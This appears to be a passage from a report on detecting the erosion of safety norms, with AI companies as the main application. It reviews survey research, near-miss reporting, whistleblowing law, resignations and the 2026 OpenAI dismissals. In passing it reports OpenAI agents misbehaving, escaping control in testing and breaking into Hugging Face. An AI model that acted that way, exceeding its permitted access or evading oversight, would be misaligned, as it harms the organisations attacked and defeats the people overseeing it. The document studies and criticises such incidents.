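*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) summarises three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Beus and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and its injury rate, across 11 studies. The second meta-analysis found that a better climate went with fewer accidents. The correlation was 0.22 in 25 studies that compared climate with past accidents and 0.35 in six that compared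 it with later ones. The third found a correlation of −0.39 across six studies.

These correlations are real but modest. Suppose the correlation between climate scores and accidents across a company's sites is −0.3. If both are normally distributed, about 60% of the sites in the worse half for climate will also be in the worse half for accidents, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. A survey is therefore a reasonable way to decide where to look first, but a good score doesn't show that a site is safe.

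Morrow and colleagues studied US nuclear power plants. Their study is more relevant here because they measured plant safety as well as injuries. They used a survey from the summer of 2010, for which the survey team had invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site. The 2,876 people who gave usable answers came from 63 sites, 97% of those operating. The researchers cut the survey from 110 items to 60 and compared each site's average score with its record in 2010 and 2011.

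| Outcome | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns that site staff took to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that pointed to wider problems | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
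| Injuries that kept staff from their normal work | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, and all 13 had the expected sign. If the score had been unrelated to the other measures, about one would have been significant by chance. Still, the study can't show that a poor climate caused the later trouble. Plants that scored badly in 2010 were often already having a bad year, and the researchers didn't adjust the 2011 results for that. Old equipment and overworked staff, for example, might cause both a low score and frequent shutdowns.

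Questions about staff's own responsibility for safety were nearly useless. Nearly everyone agreed that raising safety concerns is their job, with an average rating of 6.54 out of 7 and little difference between people. The ratings also had little relation to most outcomes. Questions about whether colleagues promptly report problems were much more useful, which suggests asking people about their workplace rather than themselves.

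### How soon a survey goes out of date

Most companies that survey their staff do so no more than once a year. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) tested how long the results stay useful. It compared 7,467 responses to a 2007 survey of a multinational chemical company, from 42 sites in 12 countries, with more than 14,000 incidents from the two years before the survey and the two years after.

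The questionnaire had only eight items, adapted from Zohar and Luria. The researchers adjusted for other differences between sites, such as the region and how hazardous the chemical processes were, and calculated what share of the total variation in incidents the climate score accounted for beyond those differences. Minor incidents needed first aid at most or caused less than $10,000 of damage. The more serious ones included broken bones and damage of up to $150,000.

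| Period after the survey | More serious incidents | Minor incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 months | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 3 months | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| 4 months | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| 12 months | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 0.9% | 5.4% |

Bergman and colleagues concluded that a survey stops predicting more serious incidents after three months, and recommended repeating the survey at least every quarter. The early decline in predictive power would also explain why studies that count accidents over a whole year find weak effects.

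The evidence is weaker than the thousands of responses suggest, because the study compares only 42 sites. With so few sites and so many adjustments, a random number in place of the climate score would account for about 2% of the variation on average. The researchers' threshold for treating a result as worth interpreting was 1%, which is too low. The 5% figures could also be due to chance. The 10.8% figure is harder to dismiss, but it was the largest of 96 results. Quarterly surveys are therefore a sensible precaution for a company whose work changes quickly, but nobody has shown that three months is the right interval.

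### Snorre Alpha

On 28 November 2004, the oil company Statoil lost control of a well on Snorre Alpha, a platform off Norway, and gas rose from the seabed around it. A spark could have destroyed the platform. The crew regained control of the well, and nobody died. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) credit the crew's imagination for the recovery and blame the blowout on a culture of optimising business performance that had spread to safety-critical work.

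Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture in 2003. *Assessing safety culture* (Antonsen, 2009) compared the results with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. Norway's petroleum regulator had found that people failed to follow procedures and assessed risks poorly, and that managers were not involved enough. The survey had given little warning of these problems, and anyone who relied on it would have thought the platform was in reasonable shape.

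Antonsen's comparison is a serious warning, but there are two other possible explanations for the gap between the survey and the investigation. By Bergman and colleagues' estimate, a survey from 2003 would have been out of date long before November 2004. Habits such as ignoring procedures usually take longer than a year to form, though, so at least some of the problems were probably there when staff filled in the questionnaire. Hindsight may also have made the investigators judge the platform more harshly, and nobody investigated a platform that had not had an incident in the same way for comparison.

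Even so, a correlation of −0.3 is weak enough to allow cases like Snorre Alpha. A survey can be useful across 63 plants and still be badly wrong about one of them, which matters for an AI company because it can survey only itself.

### Why an eroded norm can get a good score

The third team in the table, where all eight people answered 5, has the best possible mean and perfect agreement. Suppose the item was "We finish the required safety tests before release". The team may do exactly that, or the list may have shrunk from ten tests to six some years ago and the team may believe that six is the full list. The team would honestly answer 5 in either case. The agreement check can't distinguish the two cases because it was designed to find shared beliefs, and an eroded norm is also a shared belief.

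In the earlier worked example, every hurried release got 20% less testing time than staff considered normal at the time. A quarterly survey asking them whether releases got enough testing would probably have shown a flat score while testing time fell by more than half.

Accidents can correct such beliefs. At the chemical company, sites that had recorded more problems worth learning from over the previous year scored worse for climate in the survey. But a company whose norms are eroding usually hasn't had an accident yet, so its staff have had no reason to lower their scores.

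Staff turnover can raise a survey score without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 80 people in a company of 100 answer 4 and 20 worried people answer 2, for a mean of 3.6. If half of the worried people leave and nobody replaces them, the mean rises to almost 3.8. People who don't reply can also distort the score. About half of those invited to the nuclear survey responded, as did 58% of those invited at the chemical company. A company should therefore publish the response rate with the score and ask people the same questions when they leave.

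Some questionnaires fail to pick up differences between groups of staff. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, used a safety culture scale at one nuclear plant, but the scale didn't distinguish between groups that should have differed. Similar scores across a company's departments therefore don't prove that all of them are equally careful, because the scale may be too blunt to detect differences.

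### What interviews and focus groups add

An interviewer can ask what people mean by their answers. On a questionnaire, an engineer might just tick a box saying that the team "always" reviews alerts. An interviewer who hears the same answer can ask how the team reviewed last week's alerts, and might learn that somebody reads a random 50 of them. The interviewer can then ask when the team started doing this, who decided it, and what the team did before.

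Good interviewers ask staff to describe what happened before asking for their opinions, for example by having them go through the last release day by day. They compare this account with the written procedure only afterwards, because people tend to recite the procedure if it is in front of them. New staff are especially useful to interview because things still surprise them, and long-serving staff because they remember how the work used to be done. If the two groups describe different tests under the same name, the norm has probably changed.

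Focus groups let people correct each other. One tester might say that a failed test always delays a release, and another might remember a time it didn't. This works badly when their boss is in the room. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* describes a six-year study of US organisations in which researchers avoided this problem by interviewing managers one by one and holding focus groups with the workforce. They also gave everybody a survey.

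Interviews can also explain a change in survey results. In 2017, the regular questionnaire of Norway's offshore safety regulator showed a worsening safety culture, while its indicators of major accident risk were improving. The regulator sent interviewers to find out why. According to Havtil's *RNNP*, more employees were uncertain or worried about whether recent changes had unintentionally increased the risk. The regulator would have missed this concern if it had looked only at the accident indicators, and it might have assumed that accident risk was already rising if it had looked only at the survey.

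Outside interviewers help because they don't share the company's idea of normal. Norway's rail regulator made the national rail administration's safety authorisation conditional on improvements, including to its safety culture. An outside firm, DNV, then assessed that culture and assessed it again a year and a half later, as Rolfsen describes in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*. The second assessment matters because interviewers' impressions are hard to quantify, and the best comparison is with what the same interviewers heard last time.

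Interviews have the same basic weakness as surveys. In 1985, most of NASA's booster engineers would have told an interviewer that the O-rings were safe to fly. It would have been better to ask how much O-ring damage they would have accepted before the first flight, when the answer was none. But the interviewer has to know the baseline to ask this question.

### What AI companies are asked to do, and what they have published

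The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, commits companies to promoting a "healthy risk culture". It lists examples of what would indicate one:

- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can question decisions about serious risks.
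- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks have enough independence to do so without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
- The company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and doesn't retaliate against those who speak up.

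These are examples, so a company could satisfy the Code without running a survey. The Code also doesn't specify the questions, a pass mark or how often to run the survey. The survey it describes would help find out whether people are afraid to speak, but it would be less useful for detecting erosion, because staff who believe that six tests are the full list can feel comfortable raising concerns and still have none to raise. A company that runs the survey could add a few questions about what people did, with almost no extra work.

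None of the leading AI companies seems to have published a safety climate survey of its staff, and the Future of Life Institute's survey is addressed to the companies themselves. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, which Anthropic published in December 2025, is the closest thing. It combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers with 53 interviews and data on how staff used the company's coding tool. The questions were about productivity and skills, but some staff worried about losing the skills they need to check the AI's work, which is a safety matter if they also review its code. The design would suit a safety survey well, because the company could compare staff's answers with its records.

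In early 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report on AI risks that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone had talked to more than 200 people, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It reported that many safety staff worried about the incentives driving their executives' decisions, and that some thought their company's security or containment was inadequate.

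The report showed that such worries existed inside several companies at once, when few employees would state them publicly, but it is poor evidence of how common the worries were. The 200 also included officials and outside experts, the authors didn't draw a random sample of staff, and people who agree to talk privately about AI risk are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The authors also used the report to argue for strict legal limits on AI development. Since they didn't ask each company's staff a fixed set of questions, nobody can repeat it to measure what has changed.

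### Six questions to repeat each quarter

A questionnaire for detecting erosion should ask about recent events, because people can remember what happened even when their idea of normal has changed. The six questions below are an untested draft. Each should offer "this didn't come up" as an answer, since otherwise people will guess.

| Question | What a change could reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Which of these ten safety steps did your team finish before its last release? | Steps that are disappearing from practice |
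| 2. The last time a deadline clashed with one of these steps, which gave way? | Growing production pressure |
| 3. How many times in the past three months did your manager delay work to finish one of them? | Whether managers still accept the cost |
| 4. The last time you doubted that a model was safe, whom did you tell, and what answer did you get? | Concerns that stop at colleagues or get no reply |
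| 5. How much of the last alert, transcript or code change you approved had you read? | Reviews that have become a formality |
| 6. How many days of safety testing did the last release get, and how many did the rule require? | A shorter test that people take for the full one |

The first question should list the steps from the original baseline, including any the company has since dropped. Otherwise people will answer based on the current list. The sixth question tests what staff know as well as collecting their reports. If the rule is 20 days and most newer staff answer nine, the company has found that the norm has eroded, even if everybody is content.

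The company can check several of the answers against its records. If staff say they read whole code changes but the timestamps show four-minute approvals, the company should look into the difference before trusting either. It can't check answers to the fourth question this way, because a doubt that someone kept to themselves leaves no record. That may make the question the most valuable of the six, but people will answer it honestly only if they believe the survey is anonymous. The company should combine results from small teams before reporting them, and have an outside firm hold the individual answers.

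The company should also avoid drawing strong conclusions from one quarter's results. Suppose 40 people answer the second question each quarter, and the share who say the safety step gave way rises from 20% to 35%. That rise is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 200 people, the same rise would be more than three times its standard error. A small company would have to see whether the change persists over several quarters, or send somebody to ask the 14 people who said the step gave way what happened.

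## Reports of concern, near misses and resignations

A quarterly survey may reach people three months after they noticed a problem, and it may not include a question about it. Many dangerous industries therefore also let staff report a problem on the day it happens. The best-known of these schemes has run in American aviation since 1976.

### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA.

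The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over them, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. Anyone involved in aviation may send NASA a report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. They describe what happened and why they think it happened.
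2. NASA's staff set aside reports of accidents and crimes, which get no protection, and pass them to the authorities with the names attached.
3. At least two analysts read each remaining report. They may phone the reporter with questions, and if the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
4. The analysts return the slip with the reporter's name and a date stamp, keep no copy, and remove other details that could identify anyone.
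5. NASA adds reports to a public database and prints instructive ones in a monthly bulletin.

The slip gives pilots a reason to take part. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't fine pilots or suspend their licences if they filed a report within ten days and the mistake was unintentional. The waiver doesn't apply if the event showed that they were unqualified, or if the FAA has found them in violation in the previous five years. A separate rule stops the FAA from using the reports to punish people, unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA says it has received over two million reports and never revealed a reporter's identity.

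A pilot who has made an honest mistake is therefore safer reporting it than keeping quiet. But this makes the reports over-represent mistakes that the FAA might have heard about anyway, such as flying at the wrong altitude while a controller is watching on radar.

AI companies seem to have no shared system like this, although a near miss in one company's tests could warn the others, as United's near miss could have warned TWA. Hiding a reporter's identity would be harder than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same routes. Only three people may have run a particular test on an unreleased model, so their colleagues could easily guess who wrote the report.

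### What a count of reports can't show

Reports of unsafe events can fall even when the events become more common. Suppose a company has 40 unsafe events one year and staff report half of them, which makes 20 reports. If there are 60 events the next year but staff report only a quarter, the number of reports falls to 15. NASA warns users of its database that the number of reports gives only a lower limit on the number of events.

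Most incidents can go unreported. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with cases of patient harm that doctors had found in medical records. Staff had reported only about 14% of the cases. In 61% of the cases, according to hospital administrators, staff had not thought the event needed reporting. Reporting systems, like exception registers, therefore tend to miss what staff consider normal.

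More reports can also be a good sign. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, compared eight hospital units in a 1996 study. Contrary to her expectations, the better-led units had higher rates of detected medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to discuss mistakes.

Recent figures from OpenAI are just as hard to interpret. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents by early October 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. These figures count different things. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also notes that OpenAI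 had spent the preceding months reviewing its agents' activities. A company that searches harder finds more incidents even if control has not worsened, so neither figure can show whether control was getting worse.

Auditors can help to estimate how many events are missing. Suppose staff report 20 events, and auditors who haven't seen the reports find 30, of which 12 are also among the 20. Staff therefore reported 12 of the auditors' 30 events, or 40%. If they reported 40% of all events, the total is 20 / 0.4, or 50:

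total = reported × found by auditors / on both lists = 20 × 30 / 12 = 50

The two lists contain 38 different events, and an estimated 12 more are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of the next catch are marked. With numbers this small, the estimate could easily be off by a dozen in either direction.

The formula also assumes that the two sources are independent, which they rarely are. Conspicuous events tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. If another 30 events had left no trace that staff or auditors could find, the formula would still give 50 when the true number was 80. The estimate can also be too high, if staff don't report what they expect auditors to find. Auditors should therefore pick jobs at random and read the staff reports only afterwards.

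The share of events that staff report is more useful for detecting erosion than the total, as with the exception register. But a fall in this share may also mean that people have become less willing to mention problems they recognise.

### Who speaks up, and who listens

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from various industries for a 2003 study of silence at work, and 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with their boss. They most often feared being seen as troublemakers, and some thought speaking up would change nothing. Forty interviews can't show how common this silence is at AI companies, but the two reasons for it need different remedies. An anonymous phone line may help people who are afraid, but it does little for those who think speaking up is pointless.

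Some of the fear of speaking up is justified. Ethan Burris, a management researcher, found in 2012 that managers tended to rate employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who spoke up in support of it, and were less likely to back the challengers' ideas. This is a particular problem once a norm has eroded, because anyone who wants it back is then challenging existing practice.

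Companies that receive more internal reports from their staff seem to do better. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US companies, and found that companies with more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. The American nuclear plants described earlier tended to have a worse safety culture when more concerns were taken to the regulator. Both findings are correlations, but they are consistent with each other, because people usually raise a concern internally before taking it outside. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme had done so. Many internal reports and few external ones are therefore a better sign than the reverse.

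Employees may raise a concern and get an answer, yet nothing may change. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that safeguards in the testing of new models were inadequate, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously. Its August reply to a congressman's questions did not mention the emails, according to a later letter from lawmakers described in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

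This is better evidence of production pressure than most because it comes from messages written at the time, not from memory. The pressure here apparently took the form of an instruction, which was rare at NASA. But reporters may not have seen the whole exchange, and although two warnings came true, we don't know how many others the executives received that did not. A company could find out by recording what it changed in response to each concern. If concerns hardly ever change anything near a launch, staff will eventually notice and stop raising them.

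### Channels in AI companies

OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy in January. Employees may take concerns to their manager or to the personnel, compliance or legal departments, and since April 2024 they have also had a 24-hour anonymous line. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies, including California's attorney general. Current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets except in such protected disclosures.

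OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. Some issues may also go to the board's audit committee. The security staff also investigate leaks, which could make employees hesitate to tell them anything. The announcement gives no figures on how many concerns OpenAI receives or what happens to them.

Other companies have been slower to publish. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned the officer in charge, but the framework summarized the process and did not include the full policy. In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, found that five of six leading AI companies had not published their whistleblowing policies. It launched a campaign asking them to publish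 the policies first, and then data on how many reports they receive and how these end. The data would be more useful for detecting erosion, since a policy can stay the same for years while people stop using it. The campaigners had also spoken to employees who did not know or trust their company's procedures, including one who found it uncomfortable even to ask about them.

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. The company may not punish these employees for reporting that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.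 Employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and inform their officers and directors of reports and responses at least once a quarter. The monthly updates are a sensible way to counter the belief that speaking up is pointless. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports that reach the state. This would give outsiders a first series of numbers, though such counts are always ambiguous.

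The law covers some kinds of erosion better than others. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who sees the company skip a promised test can report a violation. But if the accepted testing time slips from 20 days to 16 and the framework doesn't specify a number of days, there is probably nothing to report. The law also may not cover the person who notices, such as an engineer who builds test environments but has no formal responsibility for risk.

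SB 53 doesn't protect people who take a concern to the press or to an outside safety group. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, told followers he knew of no law protecting such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He has a point, since companies could hardly keep any secrets if staff alone decided which private groups should hear them. But the lack of protection leaves a gap when the concern is a lasting loosening of safety norms that breaks no law, because outside experts may be the only people able to recognise it.

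### Resignations as testimony

Some people who stop trusting internal channels leave and explain why in public. Five well-known cases differ in how much each person saw firsthand. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

| Person | What they saw at first hand | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, 2024, co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI | His team struggled to get computing power, though OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total | Safety had "taken a backseat" to products |
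| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024, governance researcher at OpenAI | Colleagues leaving one by one; growing influence of communications staff over what researchers could publish | OpenAI would not act responsibly around the time of AGI |
| William Saunders, 2024, safety researcher at OpenAI | Long periods when he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen models | OpenAI alone could not be relied on to decide responsibly about AGI |
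| Jacob Coxon, 2026, researcher at Anthropic, formerly at OpenAI | Work inside two of the competing companies | The companies were "gambling with our lives" |
| David Robinson, 2026, oversaw OpenAI's safety reports | Twelve launches, and no colleague he knew of with experience in aviation, nuclear or financial safety | The company was failing to take enough care |

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports Leike's complaints and Kokotajlo's reasons. Saunders described the access problem to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes Coxon's warning about the race between companies. Coxon resigned days after reading an outside report on OpenAI's agents, so his testimony is better evidence of how an informed person judged public facts than of conditions inside Anthropic. Robinson's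 account of his colleagues is in the long extracts from his essay that thezvi reproduces.

All five believed that companies were moving too fast for the care they took. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five had worked at OpenAI. They also disagree about the main danger. Kokotajlo and Coxon mostly fear what much more capable systems might do, while Robinson's complaints are about ordinary safety practices of the kind expected in industries such as aviation. His account is useful because readers who dismiss talk of superhuman AI can't dismiss it for the same reason.

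They also make different claims about change. Leike said that safety had lost ground to products, which describes erosion. Robinson's main argument is that the models have become far more dangerous and the company's practices haven't kept up. If he is right, a comparison with OpenAI's past practice might show no decline even though the company was becoming less safe. Robinson left in 2026 after three and a half years at OpenAI, so he had stayed on when Leike and Kokotajlo resigned. He may have seen things get worse after they left, or he may have decided that the same level of care was no longer enough.

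Resignation letters come from a very selective sample. Suppose five employees of a 1,000-person company resign publicly because they believe its safety norms are slipping. Their letters would be much the same whether 50 or 500 employees held that belief. People who leave because they prefer another job don't write essays about safety, and some who do write have joined a competitor, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic.

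Public resignations can also understate concern, because some people who leave stay silent. Kokotajlo gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI. Until May 2024, the company's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned if they disparaged it, and it dropped the terms only after journalists revealed them. Public resignations have increased since then, which may be partly because speaking out has become less risky, just as incident reports may increase because people are more willing to file them.

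In 2024, Kokotajlo said that about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI employees working on AGI safety remained, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. The loss of nearly half a specialist group is harder to attribute to a few unusual personalities, though Kokotajlo didn't know everyone's reasons for leaving. In 2026, 1,386 people signed a petition to slow AI development. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of staff at the leading companies, in a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Most signatories still had their jobs, so the petition helps correct for the bias of resignation letters, which come only from people who leave. But it asked for the whole industry to slow down, which someone could want while still thinking their own employer was careful.

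Such testimony is most useful as a list of things to check. An auditor could compare the computing power Leike's team received with the promised 20%, test Saunders's claim against old access logs, and check Robinson's observation simply by reading staff CVs. A claim that safety has a low priority is much harder to confirm, even if true, unless the person making it can point to a decision and a date.

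### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model that supposedly made it more powerful while revealing less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research whom METR had contracted for its investigation. They asked the three OpenAI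 researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI dismissed them in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the site, and the three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

OpenAI first said that the safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The researchers say they received nothing in writing, and each remembers a different explanation.

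| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He had permission, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

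An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that the company didn't object to Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what it did object to. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints the statement in full.

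Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it won't publish for privacy reasons. Confidentiality is also a safety norm, since a stolen design could let a less careful company build the same model. Self-deleting messages make a leak hard to investigate. Even Anthropic's agreement to give METR employee-like access excludes model architectures from what staff should share. But all three had publicly criticised the pace of AI development or their employer, and Korbak and Balesni had argued internally against designs that would make models harder to monitor. OpenAI would have an obvious interest in presenting a dismissal for dissent as a matter of confidentiality.

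The dispute is partly about whether a norm had changed. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they followed the working norms of the time, and that the company was still inventing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation. They argue that if people can lose their jobs in September for conduct that was normal in August, everyone else has to guess what is allowed. OpenAI says that the policies were clear. A dated copy of the rules on contact with outside groups, and a record of how managers had applied them before, would settle much of this disagreement without revealing any secrets.

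In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that he had checked a document on safety for sensitive content before sharing it with three outside researchers, much as Balesni says he did. OpenAI disputed Aschenbrenner's account. Whichever side was right in each case, two similar disputes in 30 months suggest that at least some staff were unclear about what they could share outside the company.

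The three researchers warn of a chilling effect, in which others keep quiet for fear of the same treatment. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he has an interest in the matter, but such an effect is plausible whatever OpenAI's motives were. Employees who see three outspoken colleagues escorted out without a public explanation have to guess why, and the safest guess is that speaking up played a part. OpenAI's assurance that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns won't do much to reassure people who already doubt it.

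Constantin reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three dismissed employees had shared and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The answers might explain the dismissals but wouldn't show how they affected the remaining staff. OpenAI could measure that effect by comparing the concerns staff raised in the months before and after 1 October with the problems auditors found in the same months. If auditors keep finding as many problems while staff report a smaller share of them, the dismissals have probably made staff less willing to raise concerns.

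## Observers, inspectors and embedded evaluators

Staff can't report a loosened norm that they have stopped noticing, and some who do notice keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs. An outsider who watches the work can avoid both problems if staff behave as usual while being watched. Airlines, nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have all tried to arrange this. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting outside assessors work inside their companies.

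### Watching ordinary flights

Airline pilots regularly fly with an examiner who can fail them, which gives them a strong reason to follow procedures on those flights. In the 1990s, the psychologist Robert Helmreich and his group at the University of Texas worked with US airlines to develop the Line Operations Safety Audit, a method for observing ordinary flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, published a manual for it in 2002.

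1. Managers and pilots' representatives agree that the airline won't punish anyone for what observers see.
2. The airline trains observers, most of them its own pilots, until they classify the same events in the same way.
3. An observer asks a crew for permission to sit in the spare cockpit seat on a scheduled flight. The crew may refuse.
4. The observer writes down each threat, meaning something outside the crew's control that makes a mistake more likely, and then each error and how the crew dealt with it. The form contains no names.
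5. People who know the airline's procedures go through the forms and remove any "error" that didn't depart from them.
6. The airline chooses what to improve, tells its pilots the results and repeats the audit a few years later.

A late change of runway is a typical threat. The first officer might then enter the wrong runway in the flight computer, and the captain might catch the error while checking the entry. An accident investigator would never hear of this flight, but the audit would record the error and how the captain caught it.

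In 2000, Helmreich reported in the British Medical Journal that more than half of the errors his observers recorded were deliberate departures from procedure, such as running through a checklist from memory. Only about 2% of these departures had any consequence. Errors from lack of skill were much rarer but had consequences far more often. The deliberate departures are therefore most likely to become normal.

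Continental Airlines ran an audit in 1996, trained its crews to manage errors, and ran a second audit in 2000. According to the UN agency's manual, approaches that broke the airline's stability rules fell by 70% between the two. There was no comparison group, so other changes in those years may have caused some of the drop. But both audits used the same method, with an observer in the cockpit, so their results are easier to compare than most before-and-after figures.

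An AI company could place an observer with the people who review alerts about its internal agents. Suppose a launch meeting starts in 20 minutes, and a reviewer closes 30 alerts as duplicates after opening two of them. A colleague then notices that one is different and reopens it. The observer would record the upcoming meeting as the threat, closing the alerts unread as the error, and the colleague's action as the reason the error did no harm. Somebody would then have to compare the observer's notes with the written rule. This step would matter even more than in an airline, because an observer from the same company may also believe that opening two alerts is enough.

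Much of the work in an AI company happens silently on a screen, so an observer there would see less than an observer in a cockpit. Meetings are more promising to observe, especially those where people decide whether a disputed test counts as a pass.

### Clean hands when the auditor is in sight

Many hospitals send auditors to wards to count how often staff clean their hands. Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues (2014) measured how much the auditors' presence affects the count. For eight months, an electronic system in two units of a Canadian teaching hospital recorded every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers and tracked where the auditors were.

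| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| The same ones, one to five minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| The same ones, a week earlier | 1.07 |

Staff used the dispensers two and a half times as often once an auditor appeared. The increase was limited to the hallways where the auditor could see them, with no significant change inside patients' rooms. The system counted uses but not how often staff should have cleaned their hands, so the study can't give the true compliance rate, though it does give good reason to doubt the rates that auditors report.

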